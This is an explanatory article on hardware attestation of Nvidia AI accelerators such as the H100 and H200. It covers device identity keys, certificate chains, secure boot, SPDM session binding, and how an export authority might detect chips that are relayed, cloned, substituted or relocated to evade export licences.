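# Hardware attestation of AI accelerators and the detection of cloned or relocated chips

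## What a chip must prove, and to whom

In hardware attestation, a processor signs statements about its own identity and state so that someone elsewhere can check them over a network. The small security keys people use to log in to websites rely on it. Since 2023 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has also offered it on its accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another family.

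Companies that rent accelerators want proof that the machine's owner cannot read their data, and governments that restrict exports want to know where the chips went. The United States has limited sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the limits on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observed that nobody could know a chip's location or owner once it had left the country. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the US (cloud firms that specialise in renting out GPUs) to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips.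 What such a check can establish depends on who is asking and who physically holds the chip.

### The chip and its server

Here, "chip" means the sealed package that holds an accelerator's silicon and its stacks of fast memory. The manufacturer solders the chip to a circuit board, which goes into a server, often with seven similar boards. A data centre holds many racks of these servers. A conventional processor in the same server, the host CPU, runs the operating system, loads programs and data onto the accelerators and passes their messages to the network. A verifier's question therefore reaches an accelerator such as the H200 through a server that somebody else runs, and the reply comes back the same way. With the right tools, a technician can also take the board out of the server or the chip off the board.

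Whoever controls the host can ordinarily read everything that runs on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. On a CPU, it often takes the form of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and several can share one server. In a CVM, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and shields it from the host. The H100 and H200 GPUs also have a TEE. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from a region of its memory and exchanges encrypted data with a driver inside a CVM. A customer can then keep data on a rented GPU private from the GPU's owner, provided the customer uses attestation to check that the GPU is real and in confidential mode.

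### Signatures and what they establish

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing one bit of a firmware file (firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a device) produces a very different hash, so a checker can compare two hashes instead of the files themselves. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware or settings. The checker compares it with a reference value that the manufacturer publishes.

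A digital signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a private key *sk* that the holder keeps secret and a public key *pk* that anyone can have. Computing *sk* from *pk* is infeasible. The holder signs a message *m* by computing σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone else can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns true only if σ was made with *sk* and *m* has not changed since.

Someone who receives a public key needs a certificate to tell which device it belongs to. A certificate is a statement linking the key to the device, signed by someone the recipient already trusts. Certificates form chains, in which each key signs the certificate for the next. For an accelerator, the chain starts with the manufacturer's key and leads to the device identity key, a private key unique to one chip and fixed in it at manufacture. The device identity key certifies an attestation key, which signs the chip's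 reports.

A valid signature proves that something with access to the private key signed the message, but not what signed it or where. Manufacturers close this gap by building the chip so that the key cannot be extracted, and the reliability of attestation depends on how well they do this.

### A challenge and its answer

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the three roles in attestation. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The device, called the "attester", produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence using reference values and the manufacturer's endorsements. The relying party acts on the result. For instance, a hospital system might refuse to send patient records to a computer that failed.

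1. The verifier draws a nonce *n*, a fresh random number, and sends it to the device.
2. The device puts *n* and its measurements into a report *r*.
3. The device signs the report with its attestation key and returns *r*, the signature σ and its certificates.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's key, checks σ, confirms that *n* is the number it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.

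Without the nonce, an attacker could record one good report and replay it for years. The nonce lets the verifier confirm that the device signed the report after the verifier drew *n*. It gives less assurance about the age of the measurements because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a device may have collected them at startup and signed them much later.

A customer who runs Nvidia's checking software inside a CVM is both verifier and relying party. Fleet Intelligence seems to separate these roles. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes it as verifying identity and location for audits by the US export authority. In that arrangement, Nvidia's tool verifies and the government relies on the result, so the government has to trust Nvidia's software and servers as well as the chip.

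### Three verifiers

A customer renting a GPU by the hour wants to know that the hardware is real, that its firmware is unmodified and that confidential mode is on, but does not care which H200 does the work. Nvidia built its attestation service for this case. Nvidia promises in its documentation that the customer will get cryptographic proof, before sending any sensitive data, that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The adversary here is the cloud company, or an intruder who has taken over its host software.

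An operator keeping an inventory only needs to know whether a device is one of its own. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. A manufacturer's certificate covers the whole product line, so the operator needs a list of its own devices' keys. Unlike the other two verifiers, the operator has the machines in its own building and can send someone to inspect them when a reading looks odd. Operators already do this kind of tracking at scale. According to Martin, Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia first marketed it for mapping fleets and monitoring their health, with its use against smuggling coming later.

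The export authority has the hardest job because it must verify that a particular chip has stayed where its licence allows, and the party best placed to deceive it is the chip's owner. The owner has unlimited physical access to the chip and controls the host and local network through which every challenge must pass. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who can read the chip's private key can load it onto another chip elsewhere and have that chip answer the location check. The paper's scheme therefore works only if owners cannot read the keys in their own hardware.

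Phones and login keys also have this requirement, since their users must not be able to extract the secrets inside. But people attacking AI chips may have larger budgets. For highly protected devices, Birkholz and colleagues list defences against opening the package, disturbing the power supply or clock at a chosen instant, and reading secrets from power draw or radio emissions. A state-backed smuggling ring could plausibly attempt all of these attacks, while a laptop thief would not.

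Most owners have nothing to hide, and some would welcome a cheap way to prove it. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers win approval. But attestation depends on the owner's cooperation, because the owner can leave a chip switched off. Accelerators in large clusters break often enough that a missing response may mean that the board has failed or the chip is being shipped.

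### An H200 licensed for Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule published on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau regards these countries as posing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Washington for the names of the chip importers because his authorities lack proper records of who the customers are, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

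Suppose a cloud company based outside the US buys an H200 under a licence that names one data centre in Malaysia. Before the sale, while the chip is still in trusted hands, the manufacturer enrols it by recording the public half of its device identity key and perhaps a physical fingerprint, a measurement of small quirks in behaviour that differ between chips of the same model. Six months later, the export authority sends a challenge to the address in Malaysia and receives a correctly signed answer with the right nonce. The authority could still be wrong about the chip in five ways.

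In a *relay*, the machine in Malaysia passes the challenge to another machine and returns that machine's answer as its own. The enrolled H200 might be online in another country, working for someone else, while an ordinary computer in the licensed building forwards the messages. The signature is still authentic and fresh. A cloud company can deceive a customer in the same way by presenting a report from a genuine confidential GPU while running the customer's job on an unprotected one.

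A *cloned identity* is a second device or program that can answer as the enrolled chip because it holds the chip's secret. The clone stays in Malaysia and replies to every challenge. Unlike a relay, it needs no connection to the original chip, so the original can be anywhere and can even be switched off.

*Substitution* means replacing the registered chip with a different one, such as another H200, perhaps a faulty one bought cheaply. The replacement has its own key, so it fails a check against the enrolled key but passes a check that only confirms it is a genuine H200. A visitor counting boards would also find nothing missing. An owner who has removed a chip has reason to fill its slot, because Nvidia has said it will keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to confirm that products remain where they should be.

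*Transplant* means moving a chip package to another circuit board or server. The original server stays in its rack with its serial numbers and paperwork in order. Because the identity key is inside the package, the chip attests from its new board much as it did from the old one.

*Relocation* means moving the chip to another place, with or without its server. If someone moves the whole server, the key, the firmware, the board and the behaviour of the silicon all stay as they were at enrolment.

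A determined owner would combine these methods, relocating or transplanting the chip, using a relay or clone to answer attestation requests in its place, and leaving a substitute in the rack in case inspectors visit. But repair shops also swap boards legitimately, and operators move servers between halls with permission, so detecting a move does not by itself show a breach of the licence.

### Five questions in one

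The question "Is this the right chip?" combines five separate questions: whether the device is a genuine example of its model, which individual chip it is, what software state it is in, whether it is the chip at the other end of the current session, and where it is. Each of the three verifiers needs answers to a different set of these questions.

| Question | Customer renting a GPU | Operator keeping an inventory | Export authority |
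|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine model | Essential | Essential when buying | Essential, but far from enough |
| Individual chip | Seldom matters | Essential | Essential |
| Software state | Essential | Essential for security | Matters where the check relies on the chip's firmware |
| Current session | Essential | Matters when managing machines remotely | Matters if it inspects what the chip computes |
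| Place | Matters where law restricts where data may go | Matters down to the rack | Essential |

A chip can pass one row of the table and still fail the next. A second H200 put in the slot is a genuine H200 but the wrong individual chip. In the borrowed-report trick, the model, individual chip and software state are all correct, but they belong to a GPU that is not doing the customer's work. Relocating a chip changes only the last row. Nvidia says GPU attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and the firmware authentic. Reuel and colleagues list as an open research question whether TEEs can robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip.

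Location differs in kind from the other four. A chip can hash its own firmware and sign with its own key, but an H200 has no sensor that can detect its location. Evidence of location must come from outside the package: from the time a reply takes to arrive, from equipment around the server, or from an in-person inspection.

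## Device identity and attested state

The H200 in the Malaysian example belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the H100. Nvidia has described Hopper's attestation in white papers, developer guides and patents, but mostly in outline. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out more of the detail by experimenting on a server with eight H100s. They added logging code to Nvidia's open-source driver, intercepted the calls that fetch certificates and reports, and compared what they saw with the patents. Because the GPU's firmware is closed, they could directly observe only the messages entering and leaving the chip, including the certificates and reports, and had to infer how its internal parts work.

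### The key in the fuses

A fuse in a chip is a link that the manufacturer can permanently change to record a single bit. According to Nvidia's white paper on the H100, every chip has its own pair of 384-bit elliptic-curve keys. During manufacture, Nvidia burns the private key, called the device identity key, into the fuses. It keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private key.

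Nobody outside Nvidia can check that last step. A leftover copy of the private key would produce signatures just as valid as the chip's own, so all the later guarantees assume that Nvidia did what it describes. The public keys that Nvidia keeps could be useful to the export authority. Enrolling an H200's key would take little new work, because Nvidia would only have to record which licensed buyer received the chip with that key.

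The chip also has a Per Device Identifier, a public label embedded in the silicon. A verifier can use it to look up the chip's certificate in an online Nvidia service, or request the certificate directly from the chip.

### Five certificates

Gu and colleagues extracted the chain of certificates that links a GPU's keys to Nvidia:

1. The *root certificate* contains Nvidia's top-level public key, which signs itself.
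2. The *model certificate* covers a GPU model.
3. The *provisioner certificate* belongs to the authority that certifies individual chips in production.
4. The *device identity certificate* contains the public half of one chip's device identity key.
5. The *attestation certificate* contains the public half of the attestation key. The chip signs this certificate itself, with its device identity key.

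The verifier accepts the chain of five certificates if the first is a root it already trusts and the signature on each later certificate verifies with the public key in the certificate before it.

The condition on *c*₁ is important because an attacker may control the driver, which supplies the first three certificates (the GPU supplies the last two). The attacker could create a fake root, use it to sign a false model certificate, and continue the chain down to a "GPU" that exists only in software, with every signature valid. Nvidia's verifier therefore discards the root it receives and uses its own stored copy.

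### Secure boot

The certificates identify the chip, but a genuine chip with altered firmware could sign a false report. To prevent this, Nvidia uses secure boot, in which each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier piece has checked its signature. Nvidia developed this protection in stages, authenticating the firmware on its V100 GPUs, encrypting it on the T4, and adding an external chip to check it with the Ampere generation.

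Three small processors inside a Hopper GPU do most of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the chain. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and checks data arriving in confidential mode. The Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, gives the boot sequence for Hopper and for Blackwell, the generation after it:

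1. When the GPU receives power, the FSP starts from read-only code in the silicon and completes its own secure boot, without help from the host CPU.
2. The driver sends the FSP the memory address of a small program for the GSP, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the program.
4. That program checks the GSP's main firmware and loads it.

The host stores and supplies the GSP's firmware files, so an owner can keep the GPU from starting by withholding them. To run altered files, the owner would need Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the code that checks signatures. Some boards also have an external controller that checks the FSP's firmware first, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller…*. Gu and colleagues attribute the reply to an Nvidia engineer.

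*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) concludes that these mechanisms ensure the GPU always runs authentic, uncorrupted firmware. This is the manufacturer's statement of what the design should achieve, and its threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". A cloud customer can reasonably accept that exclusion, but an export authority has more reason to worry because the adversary owns the chip and can work on it in a laboratory.

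Secure boot does not show a remote party which firmware is running. Nvidia signs every release, including those that turn out to have flaws. It says confidential mode should stop attacks that roll a chip back to old software, but still tells users to check the attestation report for the versions they expect.

### An attestation key that depends on the firmware

Nvidia states that the GPU generates its attestation key "deterministically at each full chip reset". The same inputs always give the same key, so the chip doesn't need to store it. According to Gu and colleagues, the inputs are the chip's fused secret and measurements of particular firmware.

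This resembles an industry standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of hardware and software companies. In DICE, the hardware combines a device secret *s* with the hash of the first replaceable firmware *F* that it is about to run:

*c* = HMAC(*s*, H(*F*)), and then (*sk*_A, *pk*_A) = KeyGen(*c*)

H is an ordinary hash function, HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, and KeyGen turns the result into a key pair. The hardware then blocks access to *s* until the next reset, so the firmware can never read it. Two chips running the same firmware get different attestation keys because their secrets differ. A single chip also gets a new attestation key whenever *F* changes by even one bit.

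The device identity key then certifies *pk*_A, and the attestation certificate includes an identifier of the firmware used in deriving the attestation key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verifier returns, including a field that records whether this identifier matches the firmware in the report.

Suppose a bug in version 1 of the firmware lets an attacker steal a chip's attestation key. After an update to version 2, the chip signs with a different key. The attacker still has a working key and a valid certificate, but the certificate is tied to version 1, so a verifier that requires version 2 will reject it. The protection fails if the attacker gets the fused secret or the device identity key, because either would let the attacker produce credentials for any version.

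The export authority should enrol the device identity key rather than the attestation key. An honest owner's security update may change the attestation key, and a check against the old key would then raise a false alarm.

Gu and colleagues could see the certificates that the derivation produces, but not the derivation itself, which takes place inside the GPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) provides some supporting evidence. In this draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, the verifier looks for DICE's standard data structures in the GPU's certificate chain and compares them with reference values. That shows that the certificates use DICE's format, but not that the circuitry protects the secret as DICE requires.

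### Which processor signs

Public sources disagree about which part of the chip signs the report. In a 2023 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, which Gu and colleagues cite, the speakers said the FSP signs it. Nvidia's patents say SEC2 does, and Gu and colleagues follow the patents in describing SEC2 as the only part that can read the device identity key. According to the forum reply, the GSP has a separate "attestation partition" that signs the message.

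Sources also conflict on the boot sequence. The Linux kernel documentation describes Hopper and Blackwell as starting without SEC2, but Gu and colleagues think, from their reading of Nvidia's driver, that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. They suspect that Nvidia has been moving functions between processors from one generation to the next, which would explain why older and newer documents disagree.

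They also argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 signs, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a customer whose adversary is outside the chip and can only send it messages, but it is less convincing when the adversary is the owner. The GSP handles the driver's everyday management commands, of which Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types. An owner who shares the machine with nobody can send the GSP any of these commands, malformed or not, for months. If the GSP signs reports, security depends on the isolation between its partitions. A processor with fewer duties would give the attacker less code to search for bugs. Nvidia could settle this by publishing which processor holds each key.

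### Sixty-four measurements

After validating the certificate chain, the verifier requests the attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that the report contains 64 records, each with a type, a size and a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. Another block gives the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU's board.

The verifier uses these version numbers to download two lists of reference values from Nvidia, called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS release. Each list applies narrowly. For example, one entry in *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers only driver version 535.104.05 on the H100's family of chips. The lists have their own signatures and certificates, which the verifier checks against another locally stored root.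 It then compares each hash in the report with the values the lists allow for that record. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

Nvidia's "driver" measurements do not directly check the driver running in the operating system. In another thread on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described loading a modified driver and finding that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." A cloud customer can have the CPU attest the whole confidential virtual machine, which includes the driver. An export authority that receives only the GPU's report has no such assurance about the software around the chip.

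A chip that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by blowing fuses to permanently disable the bad channel. The repair changes the measurements, and Nvidia warns that attestation may then fail with drivers older than version 550.127.05. It advises owners to upgrade and to show the notice to their security teams. An export authority that treated every mismatch as tampering could therefore wrongly accuse owners of repaired GPUs who had not updated their drivers.

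A verifier can accept a GPU without comparing everything the GPU measured. The sample result that Kostal and colleagues give for a Blackwell GPU, which only illustrates the format, has an overall status of "affirming" but lists the chip's fuses and some of its firmware as having no matching reference values. Nvidia's own service also allows a policy to accept, as a known exception, a measurement that differs from the reference. Two verifiers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same report, so the authority would need to publish its rules.

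Most customers leave the comparison to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The customer's software sends it the report, the certificates and a nonce of at least 128 bits. The service stores each nonce with a hash of the device's public key for 24 hours, and the same server rejects a second request with the same pair during that time. The service returns the results in a signed token.

### Revocation

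A certificate can become unsafe long after Nvidia signs it, for example because someone has extracted the key. The verifier therefore checks the current status of each certificate with another Nvidia service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and its response includes a nonce so that an attacker cannot replay an old "good" after Nvidia has revoked the certificate. If the certificate is only on hold, which in the general certificate standard means a suspension that the issuer can lift, Nvidia's verifier attaches a warning.

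Revocation matters more for chips than for websites, whose certificates usually expire within months. Intel's documentation for its attestation service (2026) includes a sample result in which the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. The certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in 2027. If the sample reflects Nvidia's practice, the chip's identity stays valid unless Nvidia revokes it.

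Operators who run the checks on their own servers still depend on Nvidia. Intel's local verifier for GPU reports gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. Nvidia allows for sites with no internet connection, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

If the export authority learned that someone had smuggled an H200 out of Malaysia, it could ask Nvidia to revoke the chip's certificate. Customers who check the certificate would then refuse to trust the GPU with confidential work. But the GPU also has an ordinary mode, in which it runs at full speed without attestation, so revocation would have little effect on a smuggler who trains models on his own hardware.

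### What the host can still read

In confidential mode, the machine's owner should no longer be able to inspect or control what the GPU does. The host normally reaches the GPU's registers, small storage cells that hold its settings and status, through a range of addresses called BAR0. In confidential mode, a filter blocks most of this range, but Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the host can still manage the GPU. Nvidia has not publicly documented what each register does.

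Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acts like a hostile host. It read all 16 MB of BAR0 on an H100 in 4-byte steps, or 4,194,304 reads per run. They ran it first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

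The number of fields with readable contents fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, or about 4 KB of data. The filter hides nearly everything the host could read before. It is unknown whether the remaining 1,042 fields matter. They may contain nothing more sensitive than a temperature or a version number, and Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain what the fields are for.

The zeros are also hard to interpret, because a zero can mean that the filter blocked the read, that nothing exists at that address, or that an open register contained zero. The program only read from the registers, so it could not detect a register that returns zero but still accepts writes. It also tested only one route into one model of GPU, and servers have a separate management controller with its own connection to the GPU. The scan is good evidence that the host loses most of its ability to read the GPU's registers in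 confidential mode, but it did not test whether an owner with laboratory equipment can extract the device identity key.

### Other chips and shared designs

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes attestation of a single Blackwell GPU as identical to Hopper's, including the software calls. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, among the GPUs that support confidential computing.

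Other Nvidia devices in the same racks have their own identities. The BlueField-3, a processor that handles a server's network traffic, has a DICE certificate chain with six levels. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, Nvidia installs the fourth certificate in write-protected memory during production, and the device creates the last ones each time it boots. The BlueField-3 also has spare slots for a customer's certificates, which an operator could use to mark the device as its property. The external security controllers on Nvidia's boards follow DICE too, but Nvidia does not support anyone else's certificates on them. In the switches that connect GB200 systems (which combine Nvidia's CPUs and Blackwell GPUs), Nvidia stores identity keys in an external controller, inside the chip or in a standard security module, depending on the component.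 A rack therefore contains many identities, and a GPU's key identifies only the GPU.

The main shared design for new chips is Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022. It is an open-source hardware block that a company can build into its own CPU or accelerator. It stores a device secret, measures the first firmware and derives keys as in DICE. Outsiders can read the circuit design and the firmware, so they would not have to infer how the keys work from driver messages the way Gu and colleagues did with Hopper. They would still have to trust the factory to build the chip as designed and not keep copies of the secrets.

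AMD and Intel sell their Instinct and Gaudi accelerators to outside buyers, as Nvidia does, so the same questions apply: whether each chip has its own secret, whether firmware can read that secret, who publishes the reference values, and who can revoke a certificate. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, and run most of them in their own data centres, so a renter's proof that the hardware is genuine comes from the company that physically controls it. This proof can help against an intruder or a dishonest employee, but it offers much less protection from the company itself.

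### A genuine model and an individual chip

A passing result usually means that some genuine GPU of the right model is in an acceptable state. Red Hat, a software company whose products run workloads on confidential GPUs, published a sample result in May 2026 that scores the GPU in eight categories. A score from 2 to 31 counts as a positive finding. The GPU gets a 2 for hardware and a 0 for "instance-identity", so the verifier has confirmed what kind of device it is but not which one. In the sample from Kostal and colleagues, the CPU has a positive score for instance identity, while the GPU has no score in that category.

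A customer renting by the hour needs no more than that, but the export authority could not detect a substitution with it.

The authority can detect a substituted chip from the certificate chain. After checking the chain, its software can compare the public key in the fourth certificate with the key on record. That key certifies the attestation key that signed the report, so a substitute cannot pass just by presenting the original chip's certificate. It would also need a signature that only the original's keys can produce. The comparison adds almost no work, but it is useful only if the secret stays inside the chip, and a relay still defeats it.

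Several other identifiers look similar to the key but prove less:

| Identifier | What it is | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | A secret in the chip's fuses | Something with access to this chip's secret answered the challenge |
| Per Device Identifier | A public label in the chip | Nothing by itself; it helps a verifier find the certificate |
| UEID | A unique device number in the signed result | The verifier attributed the report to this device |
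| UUID or serial number | A string that management software displays | Only as much as the software that reports it |

An inventory tool typically reads the UUID or serial number from the driver. Whoever controls the driver can make it return any string, and the forum developer's modified driver shows that the GPU's own attestation would not reveal the change. A printed serial number is even easier to copy. These numbers work well for an operator tracking its own machines, but they are poor evidence against the owner. Nvidia included a UUID in the first version of its attestation results and replaced it with the UEID in the second and third.

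Intel's sample has results for two Blackwell GPUs in one machine. The results show the same model, firmware versions, certificate status and nonce, and differ only in the UEID. Software that checks every field except the UEID would treat the two GPUs as interchangeable.

### What a valid report omits

The third version of Nvidia's claims list has 31 fields for each GPU. Most record the result of a check, such as whether the nonce matched or whether a reference file had a valid signature. The rest include the model, the UEID, the firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

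None of the fields gives the GPU's location, so the result would look the same anywhere. The closest clue is an optional field that identifies the GPU's connections to the switches in its server. This field might change if the owner moved the GPU to another server, but it would presumably stay the same if the owner moved the whole server.

The attestation result also does not identify the chip's owner. Nvidia certifies that it made the chip but not who bought it, and reselling the chip does not change its keys or certificates. To link an H200 to a licence holder, the authority needs sales records and a way to keep them current when companies merge, fail or sell their equipment.

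The GPU's attestation report does not show what the GPU is computing. Its 64 records cover firmware, fuses and settings, but not the programs and data that a customer later loads into the GPU's memory. A GPU training a large language model could return the same measurements as an idle one. The CPU's attestation can add a measurement of the virtual machine that sends the work, if the customer can also show that this virtual machine is connected to this GPU.

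Even the facts a report covers may go out of date. Kostal and colleagues treat a result as valid only for the moment the verifier collected the evidence. Their scheme assumes that a machine's set of GPUs stays fixed after setup and requires the system to block attempts to plug in another, because the earlier result would not reflect the change.

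## Session binding: tying a computation to one GPU

Suppose a hospital rents an H200 and is about to send it patient records. A valid attestation report shows that a genuine H200 in an acceptable state answered a fresh nonce. The hospital also needs proof that the chip that signed the report is the one that will receive the records, and session binding provides it. The report alone is not enough, because its signature is the same whichever machine delivers it.

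The records reach the GPU in two stages. They first cross the network to a program inside a CVM, usually over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A driver inside the CVM then passes them to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between a server's CPU and its add-on devices. The machine's owner can intercept the traffic at either stage, so each needs its own encrypted channel and its own evidence of what is at the other end.

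### The handshake between driver and GPU

For the PCIe stage, Nvidia uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. SPDM lets one component check another's identity and firmware and open an encrypted session with it. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver in the CVM is the requester, which starts the exchange, and the GPU System Processor (GSP) hosts the responder, which answers.

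Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, describe how the handshake works between devices that have certificates:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
2. The requester picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ with a nonce.
3. The responder picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ with its own nonce. It also signs the transcript, which is the record of the messages so far, with the private key that belongs to its certificate.
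4. The requester checks the signature. Each side then computes the same secret, *g*ᵃᵇ.
5. The two sides exchange keyed hashes of the transcript to confirm that they have derived the same keys.

An eavesdropper who sees *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ cannot feasibly compute *g*ᵃᵇ. An attacker in the middle could try to replace *g*ᵇ with its own value, but the responder's signature covers both values, so the attacker would need the GPU's private key to forge it. If the driver also checks that the handshake signature and the attestation report lead back to the same device identity key, it establishes that the chip that signed the report holds the session secret.

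By default, SPDM authenticates only the responder. The requester proves its identity only if the responder requests it. A GPU that follows the default will open a session with any software that drives it, so evidence that a CVM is at the other end of the session has to come from the CPU, not from the GPU's report.

### What the formal analyses prove

Cremers and colleagues studied SPDM version 1.2 with Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or constructs an attack against it. The protocol was too large to analyse whole, so they split it into four models and proved the main security properties of each. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), Cremers, Dax and Naska combined the parts into a single model with 71 rules, and Tamarin found an attack that the separate models had missed. An attacker without any keys could begin a handshake in certificate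 mode and finish it in the mode for devices that already share a secret key. The responder would then treat the attacker as its trusted partner. The DMTF gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and corrected the standard and its reference software.

The attacker deceives the responder, which in Nvidia's case is the GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google's cloud by the cybersecurity company CENSUS, found that Nvidia's driver does not use pre-shared keys. A GPU would therefore have been exposed only if its firmware accepted them anyway.

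Cremers and colleagues proved that, in the corrected protocol, the requester is talking to the intended responder, signed measurements arrive as the responder sent them, two mutually authenticated sides agree on the transcript, and an attacker does not learn the handshake secret. Their model allows any number of devices and sessions, and an attacker who controls the network and can obtain false certificates in other devices' names. It assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable.

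For the PCIe stage, these results show that the driver shares its session secret with the GPU that signed the handshake, provided that the GPU's private key is still secret and Nvidia implemented the corrected standard faithfully. Nobody outside Nvidia can confirm the second condition, because the GPU's firmware is closed. The proof also does not extend beyond the driver to the hospital, which takes no part in the SPDM handshake and learns of it only through software in the CVM.

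### Session keys and staging buffers

The driver and the GPU do not encrypt everything with one key. Gu and colleagues found that they derive 44 keys from the shared master secret on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies, memory transfers, reports of memory faults |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | 6 | Submitted work, erasure of freed memory |
| Copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | Data in each direction, with separate keys for applications and for the operating system's kernel |

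The 32 copy-engine keys come from eight engines with four keys each. CENSUS counted 112 slots in the driver's key store and found 44 in use, so two independent investigations produced the same number.

Separate keys prevent an attacker from passing off a message meant for one part of the GPU as a message for another. Each copy-engine channel also keeps a counter that goes into the encryption and increases with every message. If the host replays an old message, the counter no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message.

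On Hopper, the GPU cannot read the CVM's encrypted memory directly, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all reach. To send data, the driver encrypts it inside the CVM and copies the result into the buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the region of GPU memory that the host cannot read. Results return the same way in reverse. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) identifies the cipher as AES-256-GCM, which also detects changes to the data it encrypts.

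The session keys keep the computation tied to one chip after the handshake. If the owner replaces the attested H200 with another in the middle of a job, the new chip has none of the 44 keys, so it cannot decrypt what is in the buffer. Resetting the original chip does not help the owner either. According to Gu and colleagues, SEC2 can perform a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

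### Six paths across PCIe

Gu and colleagues identified six routes data takes between the CVM and the GPU, and examined what a hostile host could learn or change on each. They reported their findings to Nvidia before publishing.

| Path | Purpose | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Managing the GPU | Message headers and queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Reading and writing protected GPU memory | Timing that depends on transfer size |
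| Memory faults | Telling the driver about invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Giving the CPU and GPU one address space | Queue pointers and completion signals on the SEC2 channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Erasing freed memory | The erase commands and the completion signals |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general-purpose programs | Running the customer's programs on the customer's data | Unknown |

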